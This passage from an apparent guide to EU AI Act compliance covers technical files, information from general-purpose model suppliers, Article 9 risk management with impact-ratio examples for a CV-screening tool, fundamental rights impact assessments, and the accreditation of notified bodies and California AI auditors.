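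The employer may learn less than an authority would about how accurate the system is for particular groups. Annex IV requires the file to cover accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions need to include performance for such groups only "when appropriate". A provider with a poor result for older applicants has a motive to decide that disclosure is not appropriate, though it would have to defend that choice to an authority holding the file. An employer can protect itself by asking for the group results before it signs the contract.

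The provider must keep the file, the declaration and the documents on its quality management system available to authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Each member state decides how they stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. In AESIA's example, the provider of the promotion tool leaves the access details for its backup with a notary for the whole period.

Providers and deployers may delete the logs much sooner. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. An authority that opens the file in year seven could therefore read how the tool performed in tests but find no record of how it ranked a particular applicant.

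### The simplified form and the cost

Small and medium-sized firms may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, companies somewhat too large to count as medium-sized. Notified bodies must accept the form. It allows shorter entries but covers the same topics, and AESIA tells small firms that their documentation must still address every aspect in its guide. The simplified form helps a ten-person vendor with no compliance department, but it should still include the group results, because applicants face the same risk from a small vendor's tool as from a large one's.

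In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the system's user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The first figure covers all the requirements together, so the Commission evidently expected the file itself to cost a few thousand euros.

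The estimate looks low for a first file. It leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which a supporting study for the Commission put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company without one. It also dates from before providers commonly built products on other companies' language models, so it doesn't include the work of getting information from those companies or repeating tests when a model changes. The average is a poor guide for such products because a small team can now build a CV tool on a bought model for far less than €170,000, and the file would then take up a larger share of its budget.

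A provider that writes its file now may also have to pay for rewriting parts of it when the missing standards appear.

### What the supplier of the language model provides

If the CV tool sends each CV to another company's general-purpose language model, the tool's seller is still responsible for the whole product but knows little about the model that does most of the CV processing.

The act entitles a provider that builds its system on another company's general-purpose model to some information about that model. Annex XII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the model's architecture and number of parameters, the types and formats of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the technical means needed to build it into other systems. Model suppliers must also publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content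 for GPAI models* (2026), the Commission issued the template for that summary in July 2025, with enforcement to start in August 2026. The summary may show that the supplier used web pages and licensed books, but not whether the model rates a CV lower when the applicant has a Turkish name.

Suppliers prepare a fuller account under Annex XI, covering the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. Punzi and colleagues point out that this account is only for the AI Office and national authorities. Suppliers can also withhold trade secrets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form, but the code is voluntary, and Punzi and colleagues think it leaves most of the gap open.

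A contract with the supplier could give the provider information it lacks for the technical file. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. A large employer's software vendor may be able to negotiate such terms, but a start-up that buys access with a credit card will probably get the supplier's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms to reduce this imbalance, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2026.

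The provider can still learn a good deal by testing the model without seeing inside it. It can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, remove attributes one at a time, and compare the scores for different groups. If the model's weights are open to download, the provider can also inspect the model's internals to examine which parts of a CV influence the score, and check a new version before switching to it. With a closed model, the supplier may change the product's behaviour through an update that the provider neither chose nor tested.

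Punzi and colleagues conclude that these gaps limit the evidence providers can use in their conformity assessments. That seems right where the file must explain why the tool gives a certain score, but less so where it must report how the tool behaves. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it used, integrated or modified a third party's model, which the provider knows. A missing bias test is therefore the provider's own omission, whatever the supplier refuses to disclose.

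### How good documentation is in practice

Providers do not have to finish their first AI Act files until December 2027, so the evidence on documentation quality comes from other kinds of documents.

On average, model suppliers disclose less than half of the information researchers look for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or doesn't. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use.

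The average had been 58 a year earlier, but companies changed less than the drop suggests. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, notes that the 2025 edition added indicators, made several others stricter and included four companies for the first time. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

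No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so a provider that tests the CV tool on public CVs can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on them. The three highest scorers, which averaged 78, all sell mainly to businesses, and a provider that needs documentation can take this into account when it picks a supplier. However, the index measures public disclosure, and a supplier may tell paying customers more.

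Studies of model cards show which parts developers tend to skip. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. More than 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how someone could understand the model's output. Developers seem to document what they already have at hand, but a recruiter would also need to know which uses are unsuitable and how to understand the output.

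*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a similar result in a larger sample. The researchers used software to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and properties, for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Average completeness was 54 out of 100, but only 20% for the model-card part. Software may miss information that a person would find in the text, so true completeness could be higher. Volunteers who share a free model also don't have the same reasons to document it as a company that faces fines.

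Trials of AI Act templates have so far tested whether people can use them, not whether the resulting files are good. Lucaj and colleagues wrote separate templates for data, models and applications and interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry. Eight complained that they would have to enter the same information in several places. Annex IV encourages this repetition by listing a basic description of the user interface twice in consecutive lines. Seven found the templates too extensive for someone responsible for a single task. The researchers filled in three examples themselves and concluded that the templates can help to show compliance, but they did not test whether an assessor would reach the right verdict from the completed examples.

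The other guides have similar limits. Punzi and colleagues have yet to test their 488 questions with users outside the project. AESIA developed its guide with companies in the Spanish sandbox, but it contains illustrative examples and no results from those companies' files. The sandbox also ran without notified bodies, so none had to rely on what the companies wrote.

Language models will make it easier to produce both honest and misleading files. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that drafts model cards from a project's code, settings and research paper. When the researchers withheld the paper, the number of empty sections rose considerably, because the reasoning behind a model is seldom in its code. Empty sections at least show the reader that information is missing. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act.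 To build it, researchers gave a model a short outline of a system and a chosen level of compliance, and told it to write technical documentation with coherent and realistic facts. A dishonest or hurried provider could do the same, so fluent and consistent prose is poor evidence that anybody ran the tests it describes.

### How a file goes wrong

Many weak files will probably come from providers who did the work but documented it too late. Suppose the CV tool's developers chose their training data in January and the compliance manager asks them about it in November. By then one developer has left, and another remembers excluding CVs shorter than a page but not why. The manager writes that the team removed "low-quality data". The phrase suggests a deliberate policy, and a reader can't tell from it that the exclusion may have removed most of the school leavers. AESIA advises providers to plan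 the file at the design stage and to make one person responsible for each part. Lucaj and colleagues' interviewees said that, in practice, developers would mainly record information that their tools capture automatically while they write code. If ten test reports have the same date, a week before the launch, an assessor has reason to ask when the tests took place.

Other files accurately describe a version of the product that the provider no longer sells. For example, a provider tests version 3.1 in March and completes the file. In June the supplier replaces the language model, and the provider adjusts its prompts and releases version 3.2, but the file still contains the March results. AESIA requires the version and date in the file to match the current system. Lucaj and colleagues recommend saving an unalterable copy of the documentation for each version, so that someone can later reconstruct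 what the provider knew at the time. That helps only if the provider notices the supplier's update, which is a good reason to insist on advance notice in the contract.

The most common fault may be a number without its test conditions. "94% accuracy" could mean that a CV-screening tool agreed with one recruiter about 500 English CVs for software jobs in 2022. An employer hiring nurses in Germany can conclude almost nothing from it. To make the figure usable, the provider has to state which CVs it tested and how it chose them, which jobs they were for, who decided the correct answers, what counted as a match and which version of the tool it ran. It should also give the size of each group. If the test included only 12 applicants over 55, one different decision would change their result by more than eight percentage points, so the provider should not present that result as evidence that the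 tool treats older applicants fairly.

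## Assessing the risks before use

Item 5 of the technical file records how the provider managed the system's risks. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to find out what harm the system could do, reduce it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but it doesn't define "acceptable".

### The cycle in Article 9

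In the amended act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, risk management is a loop that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. Before the first sale, it comes down to five steps:

1. Identify the harms. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and considers whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The CV tool might rank women lower, for example, or misread the CVs of people who trained abroad.
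2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use that the provider did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour could lead to. A recruiter with 400 CVs and one free hour may well reject the bottom 300 unread, whatever the instructions say.
3. Reduce the risks. The provider has to design them out as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the rest, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. If the provider can repair the software that misreads two-column CVs, a warning in the manual is not enough.
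4. Test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance.
5. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

After the sale, the provider feeds what it learns from monitoring back into the assessment.

Article 9 mentions misuse only at the second step. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard for this duty, has providers look for misuse when they first identify risks. That seems more sensible, since providers can't estimate a risk they haven't identified. The draft may still change. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November 2026.

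The provider is responsible only for risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer cuts its recruiting team until nobody has time to read CVs, the provider can do little except warn against it.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a provider that sees a poor result and then picks a threshold just below it hasn't tested whether the risk is acceptable. Neither the act nor the draft standard sets this threshold, because a limit that suits hiring would make no sense for chest scans. The draft standard only requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, so two vendors could follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

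### Calculating the impact ratio

For the risk that the tool ranks women lower, the obvious metric is the impact ratio. Suppose the provider runs the tool on 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, and the tool shortlists 120 women and 160 men. The selection rates are 12% and 16%, so the ratio is:

0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in employment law, in guidelines issued in 1978. Under it, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages the group. The AI Act sets no such threshold, so the provider may use this one or choose a stricter one.

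A threshold of 0.8 is not very demanding. If the shortlist stays at 280 people and five places go to women instead of men, the tool shortlists 125 women and 155 men. The ratio rises to 0.81 and the tool passes, although it still picks 30 fewer women than men.

The result also depends on where the shortlist ends. Suppose recruiters read only the top 100 CVs, and 35 of those come from women. The ratio is then 0.035 / 0.065, or 0.54, even though the applicants and their ranking haven't changed. The provider therefore has to test at the cut-offs employers use, with enough applicants that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

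Even a well-measured ratio doesn't show why men and women had different results. More of the men in the sample might have held a qualification that the job required. A tool could also shortlist equal numbers of men and women while overlooking the best-qualified women. Other fairness metrics catch some of these problems but may conflict with each other. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes an organisation using AI in employment that had settled on a metric it could explain to non-technical colleagues. Its representative admitted that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

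Providers may also lack the data for the calculation. CVs seldom state ethnicity, and one provider told FRA that it used nationality as a proxy. That proxy would miss discrimination against citizens from ethnic minorities. The AI Act lets providers process sensitive data to detect bias, under safeguards, but applicants must first be willing to supply it.

### A risk register for the CV tool

A risk register lists each risk with its estimate, the measure against it and what remains afterwards. A short one for the CV tool, with invented figures, could look like this:

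| Risk | Severity | Before measures | Limit set in advance | Measure | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ranks women lower | Serious: lost chance of a job, hard for the applicant to notice | Impact ratio 0.75 | At least 0.80 | Stop rewarding unbroken employment | 132 women and 148 men, ratio 0.89: acceptable |
| Tool loses part of the work history in two-column CVs | Moderate: a recruiter who opens the CV will see it | 60 of 200 such CVs | At most 10 of 200 | Replace the software that reads the layout | 6 of 200: acceptable, with a warning in the instructions |
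| Recruiters reject low-ranked applicants unread (misuse) | Serious: nobody corrects the tool's errors | 9 of 20 recruiters in a trial | At most 1 of 20 | Make recruiters open each CV before rejecting it | 4 of 20: not acceptable |
| Employers use the tool for manual jobs (misuse) | Unknown, so treated as serious | 30 of 300 vacancies in a pilot | At most 3 of 300 | Block those job categories | 2 of 300: acceptable |

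The third risk should stop the release. Four recruiters opened each CV for only a second or two, which meets the software's requirement but doesn't help the applicant. The provider has to go back to the third step and try something else, such as hiding the ranks of the lower-placed applicants. Writing "human oversight" in that row would not be enough. FRA found that the organisations it interviewed relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, and it warned that people may defer to a system's output or be biased themselves.

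Measures can also interfere with each other. One provider told FRA that removing bias on one ground may affect others. After changing how the CV tool treats career breaks, its provider should therefore recalculate the ratio for age groups as well as for women. It also has to consider the remaining risks together. A woman with a career break and a two-column CV faces two of these risks, and her chances may be poor even if each row looks acceptable.

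### Why risk scores suit rights badly

Many risk registers give each risk a single score by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. This works tolerably for physical injury, because most people agree that a broken arm is worse than a bruise, and the frequency of accidents can be measured. CEN-CENELEC's draft comes from that tradition, building on the principles of product safety and taking its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices.

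Harms to rights often fall on small groups, and a likelihood calculated over all users hides them. Suppose the CV tool can't read the files that some blind applicants' software produces, and wrongly rejects half of all blind applicants. If one applicant in 500 is blind, the fault affects 0.1% of all applicants. A matrix would class that as rare, even though each blind applicant has a 50% chance of being wrongly rejected.

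Harms to different rights also have no common unit, so averaging their scores can hide a serious one. If an assessor scores the tool 2 for privacy, 16 for discrimination and 3 for access to a remedy, the average is a moderate 7, but careful data storage does not compensate a woman for a job she lost because of her sex. Scale matters too. If 50 employers in the same industry buy the same tool, rejections that look trivial one at a time may together take away every chance an applicant had.

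Risk scores also do not match the legal test, because an interference with a fundamental right needs a justification however low its score. FRA therefore ends its four-step method by asking whether the interference is really necessary and whether the risk is proportionate to the benefits, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal, including ways without AI. The earlier steps are to describe the system, identify the people affected, and assess and reduce the effect on each relevant right. FRA adds that companies can assess risks to rights, but only courts can decide whether someone has violated one.

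Several newer methods still assess likelihood and severity but do no arithmetic with them. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes one for EU-funded AI researchers that rates both on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. It appears to be the method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guidance note that is not official EU policy. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free desktop tool that rates four indicators for each affected right (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026). The authority's underlying model splits likelihood into the probability of harm and the share of people exposed, and severity into how grave the harm is and how much effort it takes to undo.

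The ban on averaging is probably the bigger improvement, because if each right keeps its own rating, a serious risk of discrimination remains visible at the end. Assessors who replace "4" with "very high" must still decide what counts as very high, and they may disagree as much about the word as about the number. CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, but the annex is informative, which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it.

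### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

A provider can't foresee how every customer will use its tool, so Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out their own assessment before first use. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do one for every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Any deployer must do one if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

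The private employer with offices in the EU and New York is in neither group, so it does not have to carry out this assessment for the CV tool, although a city council that bought the same tool would. This distinction is hard to defend from the applicant's point of view, because the tool can harm her just as much whichever of them uses it. The private employer must still tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it.

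The council's assessment must contain six things:

- The process in which it will use the tool, for instance to shortlist applicants for office jobs.
- How long and how often it will use it. That could be 60 vacancies a year with about 150 applicants each, or 9,000 people.
- The groups of people likely to be affected.
- The specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the provider's instructions.
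- How it will put human oversight into practice.
- What it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

Article 27 does not require the council to decide whether the risk is acceptable, or to abandon the tool if it isn't. The sixth item concerns what happens after things have gone wrong. The council must normally send the results to the market surveillance authority, which might object, and must update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but the council will learn little about its own applicants if it copies the provider's text.

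Much of the content overlaps with the impact assessment that EU data-protection law already requires. The two assessments differ in several ways:

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Any organisation responsible for high-risk processing of personal data, including the private employer | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
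| Main subject | Risks from processing personal data | Risks to people from using the AI system, across all rights |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six items |
| Who receives it | Data protection authority, if a high risk remains despite the measures | Market surveillance authority, unless the exemption for cases under Article 46(1) applies |

Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer may include relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them there. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* covers both assessments in a single 64-page document. Combining them risks reducing the rights assessment to a data protection assessment. For example, checking how long the council stores CVs would not show whether its tool keeps foreign-trained nurses out of work.

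The official template is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the public can comment until 15 January 2027 and some deployers will test the draft on their own systems. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will offer it as an online tool.

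### Checklists and safety cases

A template of this kind is essentially a checklist, and many of the people FRA interviewed wanted one. A checklist reminds assessors of things they would otherwise forget, and people without legal training can use it. One expert told FRA that their organisation's questionnaire covers 50 fundamental rights and uses a description of the system to drop the irrelevant ones. But an assessor can answer every question correctly without anyone asking whether the answers, taken together, show that the system is safe.

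A safety case starts from the opposite end. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers developed the method for hazardous industries such as nuclear power, and the AI Act does not require it. For the CV tool, the main claim might be that version 3.2 does not unjustifiably disadvantage women when recruiters use it to shortlist applicants for office jobs. That claim depends on several others:

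- The tool's impact ratio is 0.89 in a test on 2,000 applications.
- Those applications resemble the ones that employers will receive.
- Recruiters read the CVs before they reject anyone.
- The provider will notice if the ratio falls after release.

The provider has to support each claim with evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. Here the third claim fails, because 4 of the 20 recruiters in the trial did not read the CVs. A checklist might not have revealed this, because the provider tested for bias, built in human oversight and has a monitoring plan, so it could tick all three boxes.

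Safety cases take longer to write than checklists and need a reader who can follow the argument and knows enough to doubt it. Someone arguing that a system is safe also tends to collect evidence in favour. A good safety case should therefore record the strongest objections and the provider's answers, and ideally a colleague who didn't write it should supply the objections. For a small vendor, a full safety case for every risk would be excessive. A checklist to catch omissions, plus a page of argument for each of the two or three worst risks, seems a reasonable compromise.

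### How assessments have worked in practice

FRA's study is the closest look at current practice in Europe. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers conducted 38 interviews in five countries, 26 with providers or deployers of potentially high-risk AI and 12 with experts. None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks, and some also looked for bias. No interviewee in the employment field mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, the right that a hiring tool most directly affects.

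The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so these companies weren't breaking them, and a sample this small can't represent all providers. An informal process also isn't necessarily a bad one. One provider of an AI system for employment held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data, which it regarded as an informal risk management system. Another case is more worrying. An employer measured its system's bias by gender and age, but its representative said this raised awareness without leading to any new processes, measures or policies.

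Canada's compulsory scheme is older. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire that converts the answers into a percentage score and one of four impact levels. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for protective measures, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score. This can move a system that is slightly above the line between levels two and three down to level two, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department answers the questions itself, so it knows how much a few favourable answers can lower the score.

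Departments must publish the results. In 2024, a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed roughly 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published only about twenty assessments. The public could therefore read an assessment for only a small fraction of the tools. The gap doesn't show how many departments ignored the rule, because many of the tools predated it or made no decisions about individuals.

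FRA notes that some of the public organisations piloting the Dutch government's rights assessment for algorithms did not have the expertise to carry it out.

None of this evidence shows whether assessments reduce harm. Researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without an assessment to find out, or at least count how often an assessment led someone to change or drop a system. Colorado's impact assessments might have supplied such data if the state hadn't repealed the requirement.

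### Whether providers will find their own risks acceptable

Article 9 adds to the conflict of interest in self-assessment because the provider of the CV tool also chooses the limits that its own tests must meet. This gives reason to suspect that the provider will nearly always find the remaining risk acceptable.

Some of FRA's interviews support the suspicion. A provider of software that detects dialects, which officials can use to check where an asylum seeker comes from, saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later in the interview said the software's evidence might influence the asylum decision. An expert pointed out if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. A provider in education said its system posed no risk to fundamental rights because it did not replace human judgement.

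But interviews can't separate self-interest from ignorance, and FRA's findings suggest ignorance at least as much. Public bodies with nothing to sell overlooked the same rights as companies. Some organisations also found faults and acted on them. One user of a reading test realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the provider to change the texts. Guidance and examples may help people who don't know what to look for more than an auditor would, but they won't help with a provider that knows its tool ranks women lower and sets the limit at 0.7.

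The requirement to set thresholds in advance is the best protection against that second kind of provider, if someone can verify when the provider set them. A signed and dated record of the limits from before the tests would let an authority check whether the provider changed them afterwards. Publishing the limits, which the act doesn't require, would help more, because customers and competitors could then ask why one vendor accepts 0.7 when another requires 0.9. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights. It also found that oversight bodies need to know more about how these systems affect people.

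## Choosing an independent assessor: competence, independence and supply

The provider of the stadium's face-recognition system will probably have to hire a notified body before December 2027, and New York already requires the employer with the CV tool to use an independent auditor. Either could hire an assessor who lacks the skill to find a fault, or one who finds a fault but doesn't report it because the client is paying.

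### Who checks the assessor

In the EU, a national accreditation body checks the assessors that check providers. Each member state has one such body, a non-profit organisation with public authority, which its counterparts in other countries periodically evaluate. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains how this system applies to AI. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but are hardly neutral about its value.

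An accreditation body reads the assessor's procedures, examines its staff's qualifications and watches some of them work with a client. A firm accredited to certify lifts may know nothing about face recognition, so a buyer has to read the scope on the accreditation certificate, not just look for the logo.

An assessor also needs government approval to become a notified body. The notifying authority in its member state verifies the assessor and then informs the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a page by Bundesnetzagentur, the German notifying authority for radio equipment, states that only notified bodies may perform conformity assessment under the AI Act (apart from providers who assess themselves). Applicants usually show their competence with an accreditation certificate. They can submit other documents instead, but the Commission and the other member states then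 have two months to object rather than two weeks.

Accreditation bodies mostly check how an assessor works and seldom learn whether a particular conclusion was right. Notified bodies for medical devices have missed serious faults while holding every approval they needed.

### What the standards cover

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against international standards, and the choice of standard determines what the assessor's certificate can show.

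| Standard | Who must follow it | What the result can show about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | The seller has certain procedures and follows them |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | The same bodies, when the management system concerns AI | The same, from auditors who meet extra requirements on AI knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A particular version of the tool meets stated requirements |
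| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test result, and how the laboratory obtained it |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | What an inspector found in a particular item at a particular time |

Certification firms are most likely to offer the seller of the CV tool a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its work. The auditor checks, for example, that the seller sets a limit for bias, tests each version against it and has a manager review the result. The auditor then samples records to see whether staff follow these steps.

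Suppose the vendor sets its limit for the impact ratio at 0.7, measures 0.72 and approves the release. The records are complete and everyone followed the procedure, so the auditor may well grant the certificate, even though the tool shortlists women at 72% of the rate for men. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests product conformity. An employer who reads "ISO 42001 certified" on a vendor's website should still ask for the test results, because the certificate concerns the vendor's organisation.

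For biometric systems such as the stadium's, the outside assessment under the AI Act covers both the technical file and the quality management system. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's association of accreditation bodies therefore recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for assessors who do this work. The recommendation is not binding, but neither the EU nor any member state had chosen a different standard.

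Assessment is less uniform for AI inside regulated products, because the assessor follows the procedure in each product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues compared these procedures and found that several include no audit of the quality management system. An assessor using one of those might examine a product's design thoroughly without checking whether the manufacturer has a working system for noticing faults after the sale. For some machinery, boats and radio equipment, the association recommends the management-system standard instead, and adds that auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

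### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Under Article 31 of the act, a notified body must have legal personality in a member state, suitable cybersecurity and an organisation that gives others confidence in its results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*. *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the same provision, shows that the body must also be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. A firm that helped write the stadium system's technical file therefore can't assess that system.

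The act requires an assessment body to have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, the data and the act's requirements, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. A body that hires subcontractors also needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. The act doesn't specify how many staff are enough or how to test their knowledge. The Commission has planned guidelines on assessors' competence and designation, according to a document on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments.

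Very few notified bodies, possibly none, have been designated under the act. In March the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first to obtain accreditation for AI biometric systems under the act, from the Dutch accreditation council. The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that categorise people by their physical traits or behaviour. Two weeks later the British standards and certification company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types of system. Neither announcement mentions notification, yet DEKRA describes itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", which accreditation alone does not allow.

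Governments have been slow to set up notifying authorities. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, wrote that designation of notified bodies could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. It doubts that the extra year for medical devices is enough, because the bodies must first be designated and then assess the devices before August 2028. Its members would prefer to avoid a second designation, but that preference doesn't affect their calculation of the time available. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, also describes a shortage of bodies that can assess one product under several EU laws.

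The provider of the stadium system should therefore contact assessors well before it finishes its file and ask each one when it expects to be notified. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and what they may assess, so the provider can check the answer.

### California's register and its designated verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Both acts regulate the people who sell audits but do not require any company to buy one, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "new audit requirements".

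AB 1405 sets up the register. From 2029, a firm that wants to sell a covered audit must give the state its name, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must include the standards the firm applies and the basis for any accuracy claims. The firm may redact trade secrets, according to the text CalMatters reproduces.

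The act doesn't provide for an exam or inspection before a firm registers, and a firm can leave the certifications field empty if it has none. Its audit teams must collectively have the knowledge the work needs, but the firm judges whether they do unless the agency running the register adopts its own professional standards. The agency must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but buyers may still take it for one because every advertisement for covered audits has to show the registration number.

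The rules on independence are more specific:

- A firm can't audit a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie.
- It can't evaluate its own work, for instance a bias test that it designed for the seller of the CV tool.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
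- The firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text omits this ban, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client right after signing the report. That seems a mistake, because the hope of a future job can influence an auditor as much as a past job can.

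Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence, competence and report content if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards are older and more detailed than any that AI auditors have, but an accountancy licence is weak evidence that someone can test a ranking model. Complaints against accountants go to the state's accountancy board. The agency may investigate other auditors, and can remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation. Firms may not punish employees who report them.

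SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation, and requires the same agency to publish criteria for it by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Under the enacted text, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. The client may pay the market rate, but no payment may depend on the result. The agency must also work out when to suspend a designation, considering factors such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

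No law requires a company to hire a designated verifier, and SB 813 as enacted gives it less reason to do so than early drafts did. Under those drafts, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the enacted text, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change weakens the market for verifiers, but it also means that a lenient verifier can't sell legal protection.

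Virginia has gone no further than ordering a study of whether an auditing framework is feasible.

### What an assessor needs to know

An auditor of the CV tool needs statistics to judge whether a gap between men and women is real or due to chance, and some knowledge of employment law to judge whether a job requirement justifies it. A software engineer is needed to find out why the tool ranks a two-column CV badly. Someone on the team should also have watched recruiters at work, because a tool that is harmless when they read every CV may cause harm when they read only ten. Few people can do all of this, so the mix of skills on the team matters more than any one expert's qualifications.

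Personal certifications test part of this knowledge. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has offered an Advanced in AI Audit credential since 2025 to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies AI governance professionals. Both use multiple-choice exams, which can test whether a candidate knows what an impact ratio is and when to ask for one, but don't require her to find faults in a working system.

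The British government wants to develop AI assurance as a profession before regulating it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment methods and accrediting firms. The department favoured certifying professionals first, because the other two depend on technical standards that are still immature. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from their clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. This order is sensible, although a voluntary code will mostly attract firms that already behave well.

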